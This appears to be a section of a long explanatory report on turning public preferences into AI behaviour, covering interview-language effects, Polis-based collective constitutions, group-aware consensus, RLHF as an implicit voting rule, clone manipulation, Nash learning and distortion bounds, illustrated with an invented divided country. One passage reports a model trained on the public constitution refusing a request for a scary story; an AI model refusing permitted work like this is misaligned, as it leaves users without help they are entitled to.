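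### The language of the question

Rhee and Yang gave 1,549 Kenyans the same questionnaire, randomly assigning each person to English or Swahili. Those who got English scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on political knowledge and reported more voting and less protesting. They were also less likely to say that their ethnic group was badly off or unfairly treated. English is the language of law and government in Kenya, and Rhee and Yang suggest that its use led people to suspect the survey was official and give more favourable answers. A ministry that interviewed bilingual B speakers in A's language might record less grievance than exists, even if it asked the same questions.

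The languages in that experiment don't belong to any one ethnic group, and the results could differ for a language that does. Pérez and Tavits (2018), in *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions*, found that bilingual adults ranked ethnic relations as a more important issue when interviewed in a minority language. Interview language can also affect answers to questions that aren't about ethnicity. In *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, people bilingual in Estonian and Russian supported future-oriented policies more when interviewed in Estonian, which has no future tense.

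It isn't clear that either language brings out a bilingual person's real opinion. The state could let people choose which language to answer in and record the choice. It could also randomly assign some bilinguals to each language to measure how much their answers differ.

Translation needs its own checks. Under Afrobarometer's procedure, translators first agree on what each question is meant to find out. They draft and compare their versions, and then a separate team that hasn't seen the original translates them back. The two teams settle the differences, and interviewers test the result in the field. The manual suggests local radio journalists as translators because they know everyday speech. It also forbids any change to the questionnaire at a government's request. That rule would matter a great deal in the invented country, where an official could ask for "armed rebellion" to be changed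 to "banditry" in the B version.

### What the large preference datasets contain

Outsiders can learn little about groups from most training data because they don't know who supplied it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the makers of major models virtually stopped describing their annotators after 2022. Many judgments come from very small pools of people, sometimes inside the company, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), and a volunteer project in 35 languages still got half its data in English. France's government runs a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, but *compar:IA* (2026) mentions collecting broad user categories only as a future possibility. Without those categories, nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population.

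PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, links 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries to their ratings of 21 models. It includes census-matched samples for Britain and the United States. The models' ranking depended on who was counted. One of Google's models fell four places among Americans, and one from the French company Mistral rose seven among Africans.

Kirk and colleagues also let random subsets of people choose one model for everybody. Average satisfaction in the country was higher when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative group of 100 Americans chose, but non-white Americans were worse off. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of the American sample.

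*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found disagreement within countries to be just as wide. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using answers written to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. In every country people clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share clearly favored each opposing side. Its dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English, from 3,603 paid annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers.

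*Whose Norms?* (2026) also reports that participants agreed least about situations set in their own country. Outsiders may well see a national culture as uniform when its residents disagree about it.

The invented country would still need to design its own sample. Zhang and colleagues matched their sample to India's population by age, gender, education and region, but offered the survey only in Hindi and English. Someone who reads only Tamil could not have taken part, and the regional quotas would not have shown that such people were missing.

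### Settling the result in advance

Suppose the state adopts square-root weights, under which X loses to Y. The statistics office then merges B and C into one census category, "other languages", with 40% of the population. A's weight rises from 46.6% to 55%, and X wins. Splitting A into two equal dialect groups instead would have almost the same effect. Equal weights have the same weakness, as the split community model showed. Under population weights, merging or splitting groups doesn't change A's total weight, which is a strong practical argument for using them wherever the government controls the census.

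An eligibility rule can do similar damage unintentionally. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an unscreened trial had produced poor data. They also couldn't balance the sample by race, because the survey company didn't offer that option. Suppose 80% of A, 50% of B and 40% of C would pass such a screen. The eligible public would then be 72% A, 19% B and 9% C. If the state lists only views that are the first choice of at least 10% of eligible people, C's answer, Y, is excluded before the vote.

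Weighting C back up to 15% would keep Y from losing in this case, but C would be represented only by people who follow technology news. Explaining the subject to participants, or reading it aloud to them, costs more than a screening question but excludes fewer people.

Outsiders can detect most of this if the state publishes the sampling frame, the number of people turned away in each group, and the unweighted answers. An opposition party could then recalculate the result with other weights and categories. The published figures should be group totals, not records of named citizens.

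## Writing a collective constitution

A state with a fair sample of its people can ask them to judge a model's answers one at a time, or ask them for general rules that the model should apply. These rules form a collective constitution. Anthropic tried collecting such rules in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, and called the method Collective Constitutional AI. As far as the organisers knew, nobody had fine-tuned a language model on principles collected from the public before. A later section covers the Swiss AI Charter, a set of written principles for a national model.

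### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The experiment ran on Polis, an open-source website that governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used for consultations. Polis shows each participant one short statement at a time, and the participant votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass". People can add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to one another. This probably prevents some quarrels, but it also leaves little room for persuasion.

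Huang and colleagues told their 1,002 American participants that the votes would help set the rules for a chatbot. The researchers began with 21 seed statements because people in earlier trials without seeds had been unsure what to propose. Seven seeds came from the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The researchers marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

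Only 275 statements remained after moderation. Using criteria set in advance, the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, irrelevant statements and anything too badly phrased to understand. They reworded others where they could. They counted a statement as irrelevant if a constitution couldn't make it happen, as with a demand that the AI report crimes.

The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every opinion group supports a statement. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the effective cut-off at 0.723 out of 1. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution contained that many, and they thought training was more likely to succeed if the new document was similar. They merged similar statements so that an idea would not get extra weight if several people had proposed it. Finally,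 they reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The finished public constitution has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports that the two overlap by roughly 50% in concepts and values. The public's version focuses more on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the model should do than what it should avoid.

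### What training on it changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one the public's and the other the company's. On a broad test of knowledge, the public's model scored 72.3% and the company's 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. Human raters found them about equally helpful and rated the company's model slightly higher for harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

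The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether a model relies on stereotypes when the given facts can't settle a question. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

Some answers seemed to reflect particular principles. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the company's declined to take a view. When they asked for a very scary story, the public's model refused, probably because one of its principles is "Choose the response that is least scary".

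These examples are only suggestive, since the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. When they compared the models' opinions with American survey answers, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

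### How group-aware consensus works

For each opinion group *g*, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement *s*:

*p*_g(*s*) = (agreements in *g* + 1) / (votes in *g* + 2).

It then multiplies the estimates across all the groups:

GAC(*s*) = *p*₁(*s*) × *p*₂(*s*) × … × *p*ₖ(*s*).

*Group Informed Consensus*, by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, explains the extra 1 and 2 in the formula. They set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and they prevent division by zero. They hardly change the estimate when there are hundreds of votes. But if only three C speakers have voted on a statement and all three rejected it, the formula still puts C's support at one fifth.

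Suppose the invented country votes on two principles. S tells the model to describe the conflict as the army's official history does, and T tells it to give both accounts. With enough votes to ignore the smoothing, the scores are:

| | A | B | C | Whole country | Score with language groups | Score with two mixed clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 90% | 20% | 10% | 60.5% | 0.018 | 0.366 |
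| T | 50% | 75% | 70% | 59.25% | 0.26 | 0.351 |

An ordinary vote puts S narrowly ahead. If the opinion groups match the language groups, T scores 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.26 and S scores 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.018, so T wins easily.

Suppose the software instead finds two clusters, each with the same mix of languages as the whole country. S has 60.5% support in both, so it scores 0.605² = 0.366, while T scores 0.5925² = 0.351. S wins again, although no one has changed a vote. B and C have lost their protection because neither is a separate cluster any more.

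### How the software finds the groups

The groups Polis finds depend on the statements people vote on. If most statements were about something other than the conflict, such as whether the model should make jokes, the groups could mix speakers of different languages. Polis uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which votes vary most, to place participants on a two-dimensional map, and then groups people who are close together. If statements about jokes account for most of the variation, the map may not separate the language groups.

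Missing votes make small groups harder to detect. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, so someone who has voted on very little looks like an average participant. In this country, the average mostly reflects A speakers' votes. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects that the mapping technique was not designed for yes-or-no votes, and that the grouping step can leave people in a cluster whose centre is far from their own views. C seems especially at risk of this because the software could easily merge it with B.

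The number of groups also affects the score. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, notes that Polis can report only two to five groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five, so a fixed cut-off becomes much stricter as the number of groups rises.

One alternative avoids relying on a single set of groups. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, take every other statement *y* in turn and divide people into those who agree with *y* and those who don't. They then calculate

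4 × (share of all voters who back *s* and agree with *y*) × (share who back *s* and disagree with *y*)

and average the result over every *y*. If *y* puts A on one side and B and C on the other, S scores 4 × 0.54 × 0.065 = 0.14 and T scores 4 × 0.30 × 0.2925 = 0.35. If *y* is a question about jokes that splits every group in half, S and T score 0.366 and 0.351, as they did with mixed clusters. With only these two kinds of statement on the site, T wins once more than about 7% of them divide people by language. A ministry that wanted S to win would have to bury the conflict under a great many questions about jokes. In experiments on French election data and a Polis discussion of Seattle's minimum wage, Blair and colleagues also found their measures significantly more robust to missing votes than Polis's.

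A state could also name the groups in advance and judge each statement by its lowest level of support in any group, as the platform Remesh does. S would score 0.10 and T 0.50, no matter how many questions were about jokes. But whoever names the groups decides who gets protection, and A's opposition voters would probably not be on the list.

### Who adds and removes statements

The body that runs a Polis consultation chooses the seed statements, decides which submissions to accept and controls who hears about the consultation. Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that participants had access to fewer than half of the statements people wrote.

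Huang and colleagues think their seeds made little difference, because only 21 of the 275 statements people voted on were seeds. That is plausible for their experiment, but seeds can influence the clusters as well as the list of principles. A ministry could make mixed clusters more likely by seeding the site with dozens of divisive questions about jokes and manners that don't mention the conflict. A commissioning state would also have several powers besides choosing the seeds.

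Moderators in the American experiment removed about three quarters of the submissions. Even a sensible moderation rule can remove something important. For example, a speaker of B might propose that the AI tell users whenever the government changes its instructions. A constitution alone can't make that happen, so a moderator applying the irrelevance rule in good faith could delete the proposal. It would have to be achieved some other way, such as through a law, but because of the deletion nobody would know how many people supported it.

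Merging statements can remove a principle even less visibly. Huang and colleagues condensed ten statements about objectivity and bias into four. If officials merged "give both accounts of the conflict" into "be balanced and objective", the requirement to give both accounts would disappear from the constitution without anyone having rejected it.

### Agreement that settles nothing

Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", and elsewhere the one that is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone would vote against these principles, but they don't help the model choose between X, Y and Z.

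Its more specific principles conflict. One calls for information that reflects all sides, which favours Y. Another puts facts above opinion, and many A speakers regard X as a fact. A third discourages extreme beliefs, and an official might use it against Z. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to make the trade-offs.

The consensus score adds to the problem by removing questions on which the groups disagree. Of the eight seeds marked as potentially controversial, only the one against conspiracy theories has an obvious counterpart in the finished constitution. Two of the missing seeds, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the opinion groups did not agree on them enough. T would also fail in the invented country, because its score of 0.26 is far below the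 American cut-off of 0.723. With three groups, a principle needs roughly 90% support in each to pass. The constitution would therefore contain neither S nor T, and the model's answers to questions about the conflict would depend on its other training.

It would be natural to assume that vague statements win because everyone can read their own views into them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this and found no such effect. They measured ambiguity by asking whether a rule permits each of a set of concrete cases. If a share *x* of the raters say yes, the disagreement on that case is

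4*x*(1 − *x*),

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the raters split evenly. The ambiguity of a rule is its average over all the cases. In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. They seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is preliminary evidence, because language models played the raters and the discussions were not about rules for AI. If it holds more widely, the public constitution is probably vague because people proposed vague principles and the score removed contested ones.

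A state could use the same measure before a vote, with real raters from each language group. It might ask them whether "be balanced and objective" allows the model to give a pupil X alone. If 60% said yes and 40% said no, the disagreement would be 0.96, close to the maximum, even if every rater supported the principle. The state would then know to ask a more specific question.

A constitution's effect also depends on the model that interprets it. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues in which different interpreters applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. A ministry could therefore change the system's behaviour by replacing the model that interprets the constitution, even if it kept the public's text.

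### Constitutions for communities

After the American experiment, CIP built a version that other groups could use with openly available models. CIP's *Community Models* describes a website where a community votes on principles through Polis and keeps those with high group-aware consensus. For each question, the model consults the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. Because this requires no retraining, a constitution is cheap to try, but whoever operates the service could probably replace the text as easily as a system prompt.

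One of the communities was a group of Sri Lankan journalists who covered technology policy and wanted a model that could work in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Sri Lanka has had a civil war of its own, but the principles that CIP highlights are, unsurprisingly for this group, about local government, data protection law and explaining technology with local examples. The project therefore provides little evidence on whether the method could settle a dispute like the one over X, Y and Z.

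All three communities that CIP describes finished their constitutions, but many participants then made little use of the models. CIP concluded that people could already get what they needed by prompting an ordinary chatbot, and that shared rules matter more for systems that individuals can't control, such as a school district's AI tutors. A state's official model is much more like the school tutors. CIP also found that people tended to offer abstract values before concrete needs, and it suggests starting with specific cases that existing models get wrong.

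### Starting from cases

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt on a contested subject and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

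Like a national score for matching, this average can hide failures in particular groups. In the invented country, a ranking that matched A's preferences every time and B's and C's only half the time would also score 80%.

OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company didn't show participants the final proposals, which it lists as a limitation of the study. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but held no authority. A state that copied the whole procedure could still make every decision itself.

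The same participants also rated criteria for each answer from −10 to +10 and could write their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The criteria are much more specific than most constitutional principles. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary.

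Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version, which keeps up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings for each prompt. The short version for the question about Senegal includes neither view on religion. They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. If A speakers in the invented country rate "call it an armed rebellion" at +8, and B and C speakers rate it at −8, the average is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8 = +1.6, so the criterion counts as something the model should do. Starting from cases makes the disagreement visible, but the state still needs a fair way to combine the ratings.

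### Starting from reasons

People's reasons can also supply principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) used annotators' explanations of why they preferred one answer to another, along with responses to the PRISM survey, in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave. A language model turned these texts into candidate principles, and software grouped similar ones. The model summarised each group, and a scoring step selected ten principles. For comparison, the researchers made a second constitution with an older method that infers principles from people's choices alone.

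They then surveyed 101 people. Fifty-one of them compared the two constitutions as wholes, and about 80% preferred the new one, both for personal use and for governing AI across the United States. The other 50 each rated six individual principles, three from each constitution, and showed no significant preference for either set. Models trained on the two constitutions scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and bias. But when the researchers gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, they judged that 11% of answers from the model trained on the new constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model.

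The 80% is weaker evidence for using reasons than it appears. The older method's constitution was almost entirely about style, with principles such as "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration". The new one also included values from PRISM, such as impartiality and avoiding harm. People may simply have preferred a constitution with some ethics in it.

The contrast between the two surveys is more useful to a state. People who saw principles one at a time couldn't tell which constitution they would prefer, so approval of each principle can't be treated as approval of the whole document. Bell and colleagues call their constitutions candidates and recommend that the people affected discuss and ratify them. Their software scores principles that no participant has seen, so a high score isn't evidence that anyone supports the final wording.

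### How the method stands up to capture

At the American cut-off of 0.723, A's 60% could not put S into the constitution, however the software grouped people. Apart from the small effect of smoothing, a statement's score cannot exceed its overall support, which for S is 0.605. A's 60% could still put S in if officials lowered the cut-off, or if they had to choose one of the two principles and took the one with the higher score.

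A high cut-off also lets a group inside the majority block a principle. Suppose the groups are defined by language and someone proposes that the model report court rulings against ministers. If 37% of the governing party's supporters in A reject the principle, A's support falls below 0.723 and the principle fails, even if everyone else in the country agrees. Those objectors make up less than 17% of the population. C, with 15%, could also block a principle if all its members objected. A's opposition voters are as numerous as C, but if only they objected, A's support would still be 75% and the principle would pass. The party can therefore keep criticism of its record out of the constitution more easily than its opponents in A can keep out any principle.

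Officials could also change the result by choosing the document's length. Huang and colleagues said their cut-off had no "true" reference point, and they based it on the length of Anthropic's constitution. A ministry that saw the scores first could end the list just above the first principle it disliked. Fixing the length or the cut-off before voting begins would prevent this.

Huang and colleagues published anonymised votes and their code, so outsiders can check the calculations. If a state did the same, critics might still be unable to check how participants were grouped. Gelauff found that the clusters Polis reports can't be reproduced from the votes, because the software builds each new grouping on the previous one. The state would have to publish each anonymous participant's cluster, or regroup participants from scratch after voting closed, using a method others could repeat. It would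 also have to publish every statement the moderators removed, with the reason, because a statement removed before participants saw it has no votes to examine.

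## Training on comparisons between answers

A constitution that contains neither S nor T gives the model no guidance on how to summarize the conflict. The state could instead show people answers X, Y and Z two at a time, record which they prefer, and train the model on those choices through RLHF. This way, nobody has to agree on a principle. But the reward model gives each answer one score for the whole country, so fitting it turns the disagreement into a single ranking.

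### How fitting a score becomes a vote

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores sets the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Engineers look for the scores that make the recorded choices least surprising. For every comparison in which answer *w* beat answer *l*, they count a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)))),

and they adjust the scores until the total is as small as possible. A comparison costs 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the winner is 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind.

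When people disagree, no scores can make every comparison cheap. Halpern and colleagues prove that the best compromise ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for each answer. If people compare every pair equally often, it goes like this:

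1. Raise X's score by a tiny amount. Against each rival, the loss changes in proportion to the predicted share of people who prefer X minus the real share.
2. At the best fit, no tiny change can reduce the loss, so these differences add up to zero. X's predicted wins, averaged over its rivals, therefore equal its real wins averaged over the same rivals, which is its Borda score. The same holds for Y and Z.
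3. Now let each answer also face itself, and count that as half a win in both the prediction and the data. The totals still match, and every answer now faces the same list of opponents.
4. Against a fixed list of opponents, a higher score always means more predicted wins. So the answer with more real wins must have the higher score.

In the invented country, the result is close:

| Answer | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Borda score | Fitted score (Y set to 0) |
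|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Y | 40% | – | 75% | 0.575 | 0 |
| Z | 40% | 25% | – | 0.325 | −0.70 |

X gets the highest score, but only 0.07 above Y's. The gap would have been 0.41 if people had compared only X and Y. The fitted scores imply that 52% of people prefer X to Y, although 60% do, because the fit reproduces each answer's total wins rather than the result for each pair. Y's easy wins over Z make up for most of its losses to X.

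Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. On the conflict, that helps Y, which nobody ranks last. The rule can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats red by three votes to two, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. Blue would have won if green had not been an option.

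*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more reassuring result: RLHF follows majority preferences if only one evaluator labels each comparison. A state could hardly rely on this result, since it has to ask many people about the same pair of answers to find out whether they disagree.

Developers who keep only the majority's label for each pair use yet another voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a reward to such labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. X wins two of these votes, Y one and Z none, so a close result becomes a clear one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit voting rules, and here the rule also depends on a step that engineers think of as cleaning the data.

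### Changing the winner by adding an answer

Suppose someone adds a clumsy paraphrase of Z to the candidate pool, and everyone ranks it just below Z. X still beats each rival with 60%, so its score stays at 0.60. Y now beats two opponents with 75%, so its score rises to (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.633. Y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z.

| Candidate pool | X | Y | Z | Winner |
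|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.325 | X |
| with one paraphrase of Z | 0.60 | 0.633 | 0.55 | Y |
| with three paraphrases of Z | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 | Z |
| with one paraphrase of Z and one of X | 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.51 | X |

With three paraphrases of Z, Z wins even though 60% of the country ranks it last. This depends on people liking the original better than its copies. If they liked all the versions equally, Z would score only 0.43 and Y would win. A ministry would find the last row useful, because it shows that one clumsy paraphrase of X puts X back in front when the pool favours Y.

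This can also happen by accident, because the candidates usually come from a language model, which tends to write the same few answers in many slightly different ways. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes addressing both accidents and manipulation by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, so that near-copies together count as one answer. If Z and its paraphrase counted for half each, Y would fall back to 0.575 and X would win again.

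The remedy needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to that measure. In a country with three languages, a measure that works badly in C's language might treat two translations of Z as different answers, or treat Y and Z as the same.

Officials could also leave the pool unchanged and choose which pairs people see. Suppose people often compare X with Z and Y with Z, but almost never X with Y. If 60% prefer X to Z and 75% prefer Y to Z, the fitted score for X is 0.41 above Z and the score for Y is 1.10 above Z. Y then ranks far above X, even though most people would have chosen X over Y if asked directly.

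### A score that contradicts everyone

The Borda result gives every answer its own score. A real reward model can't do that, because it also has to score answers that nobody has compared. It calculates scores from features of the text, so changing the weight on one feature changes many scores at once.

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the reward model should give the preferred answer a higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that a reward model trained on comparisons can fail to do this if it scores answers by adding up weighted features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to some richer models, including small neural networks with one hidden layer, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

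A version of their simplest example has one reader, three answers and two features, fluency and fairness. The reader cares twice as much about fairness as about fluency. The first answer is far more fluent than the other two. The third is very slightly fairer than the second and very slightly less fluent, so the reader prefers it to the second. But two of the three comparisons involve the first answer, and those depend almost entirely on fluency. If the total size of the weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on fluency and ranks the third answer below the second. With many readers, disagreement between them can have much the same effect as an imposed limit.

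If the model writes C's language badly, large differences in fluency could crowd out small differences in fairness in this way. The proofs show that such failures are possible but do not establish how often they occur. Hollender and Kraiczy also restore the guarantee for weighted sums under idealised conditions, in which the comparisons cover every combination of features evenly and the differences between answers are equally large. They suggest designing datasets with these conditions in mind. They treat the principles of a constitution as the voters, so the problem could also affect a state that trains on comparisons made under a public constitution.

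### What a bare majority gets

Once engineers have fitted the scores, they train the language model to give high-scoring answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two answers, the first of which is preferred by 51% of people. The gap between their fitted scores is log(51/49), or 0.04. A model trained only to maximise its expected score gives the first answer every time, because the second scores slightly lower. The same would happen with a majority of 50.1% or 90%.

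In practice, engineers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is the model as it stood after fine-tuning. Training then maximises

expected score − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model,

where the divergence, known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is zero if the two models give every answer equally often. This objective produces the formula from the first section, in which training multiplies the starting odds by e^(β × gap). From even odds, a 51% majority gets its answer 98% of the time only once β reaches 100, whereas a 60% majority needed a β of 10.

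The penalty makes the result less extreme, but it also carries the starting model's bias into the finished one. Suppose the starting model, trained on state media, favours X over Y by nine to one, and the state weights the three groups equally, so that two thirds of the input favours Y. With β at 1, training halves the odds to 4.5 to one, so the model still gives X 82% of the time, although only a third of the public's input favours X.

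Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the model gives each answer as often as the reward model implies. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model by roughly 29% and 41%. But a model can match the reward model and still misrepresent people's first choices. For X, Y and Z, the fitted scores imply frequencies of 42%, 39% and 19%, while the groups' first choices are split 60%, 15% and 25%.

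### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game instead of giving each answer a single score. Two models answer the same question, and each model's result is the share of people who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other's. Training searches for a model that no opponent can beat on average, usually by playing the model against versions of itself.

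For one question with a fixed list of answers and no drift penalty, the result is a voting rule called a maximal lottery. It is a set of probabilities *p* such that, for any other set *q*,

Σ *p*(*y*) *q*(*y′*) *M*(*y*, *y′*) ≥ 0,

where *M*(*y*, *y′*) is the share of people who prefer *y* to *y′* minus the share who prefer *y′* to *y*, and the sum runs over all pairs of answers.

In the invented country, X beats both Y and Z by 0.2, so the lottery always picks X. It chooses at random only when no answer beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which three people's rankings of three colours form a cycle, so each colour beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The maximal lottery picks each colour a third of the time, whereas RLHF would probably settle on one of them through some accident of training.

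Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the method because it follows the majority and resists irrelevant additions to the list. Adding the paraphrase of Z does not change the result here, because X also beats the paraphrase by 0.2. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies never affect a maximal lottery, though near-copies sometimes can.

In a divided country, this stops officials from influencing the result by adding paraphrases to the pool, but it also removes B and C's chance of getting Y. As long as 60% of people put X first, a new answer can help B and C only if some of that 60% prefer it to X.

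### How much satisfaction a vote can lose

Both methods respond to how many people prefer an answer but capture little of how much they care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this can lower average satisfaction. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could have achieved to the average the trained model achieves. They score each person's satisfaction with an answer between 0 and 1 and assume that each person chooses according to an individual Bradley–Terry model. A number η sets how reliably people pick the answer they like better.

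The worst case for a maximal lottery is

*D* = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

and no method that collects one comparison per person can promise better on every population. For a fitted reward without a drift penalty, the worst case lies somewhere between *D* and *D*². If η is 5, *D* is 2.5 and *D*² is 6.4. So Nash learning guarantees about 39% of the achievable satisfaction, while the proven guarantee for the fitted reward is only 16%.

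The drift penalty widens the gap between Nash learning and RLHF. Nash learning keeps the same bound when compared with the best model allowed to drift equally far. RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with η, and has no limit under some ways of choosing the pairs. RLHF does badly when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted scores are then accurate for that answer at the expense of the others, but training has to choose among the others.

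These are worst cases over every possible population, and a real country may do much better. They are also averages, which a large group can dominate. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning doesn't extend to groups within the population. Their method gives every group named in advance the same guarantee, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

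The improvement comes from giving different groups different answers. This seems harmless for coffee, but for the conflict it would amount to steering by group, with the dangers described earlier.

### Why one comparison hides strength of feeling

Suppose the question is whether the model should name the villages that the army destroyed. The 25% who speak B care a great deal, and their satisfaction is 1 if the model names them and 0 if it doesn't. Everyone else mildly prefers to leave the names out, with a satisfaction of 0.14 if the model omits them and 0 if it includes them. With η at 5, B speakers almost always choose the answer with the names, while everyone else chooses the answer without them only about two-thirds of the time. Each answer therefore wins about half the comparisons, even though naming the villages gives an average satisfaction of 0.25 and omitting them gives about 0.1.

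A country in which nobody cared either way would produce the same even split. If each person gives only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish the two countries. Gölz and colleagues use a similar population, with a small passionate minority and a large lukewarm majority, to prove their limit on what any method can achieve.

Asking each person the same question twice helps show whether anyone cares about the answer. If nobody cares, people repeat their first answer half the time. In the invented country, B speakers would nearly always repeat theirs, and about 66% of all people would. These figures assume that the second answer is independent of the first, which is doubtful if people remember what they said.

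In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result without repeating the question. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that researchers can construct a question to test any combination of those features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average satisfaction, but not to show how unequal people's satisfaction is. Two different comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences, because they show which opinions go together. A single question can do the same if people also say whether their preference is strong or weak.

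Two comparisons are no longer enough if preferences can take any form. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each person must compare the same pair when preferences have no known structure. The number must grow with log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average satisfaction that the ranking must detect. Each halving of the gap therefore adds a roughly constant number of repeats. One of their methods needs only a few repeats on average, because it varies the number at random from person to person. Existing datasets rarely have even that many comparisons per person. Aiyer and Shao cite a public comparison site where 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

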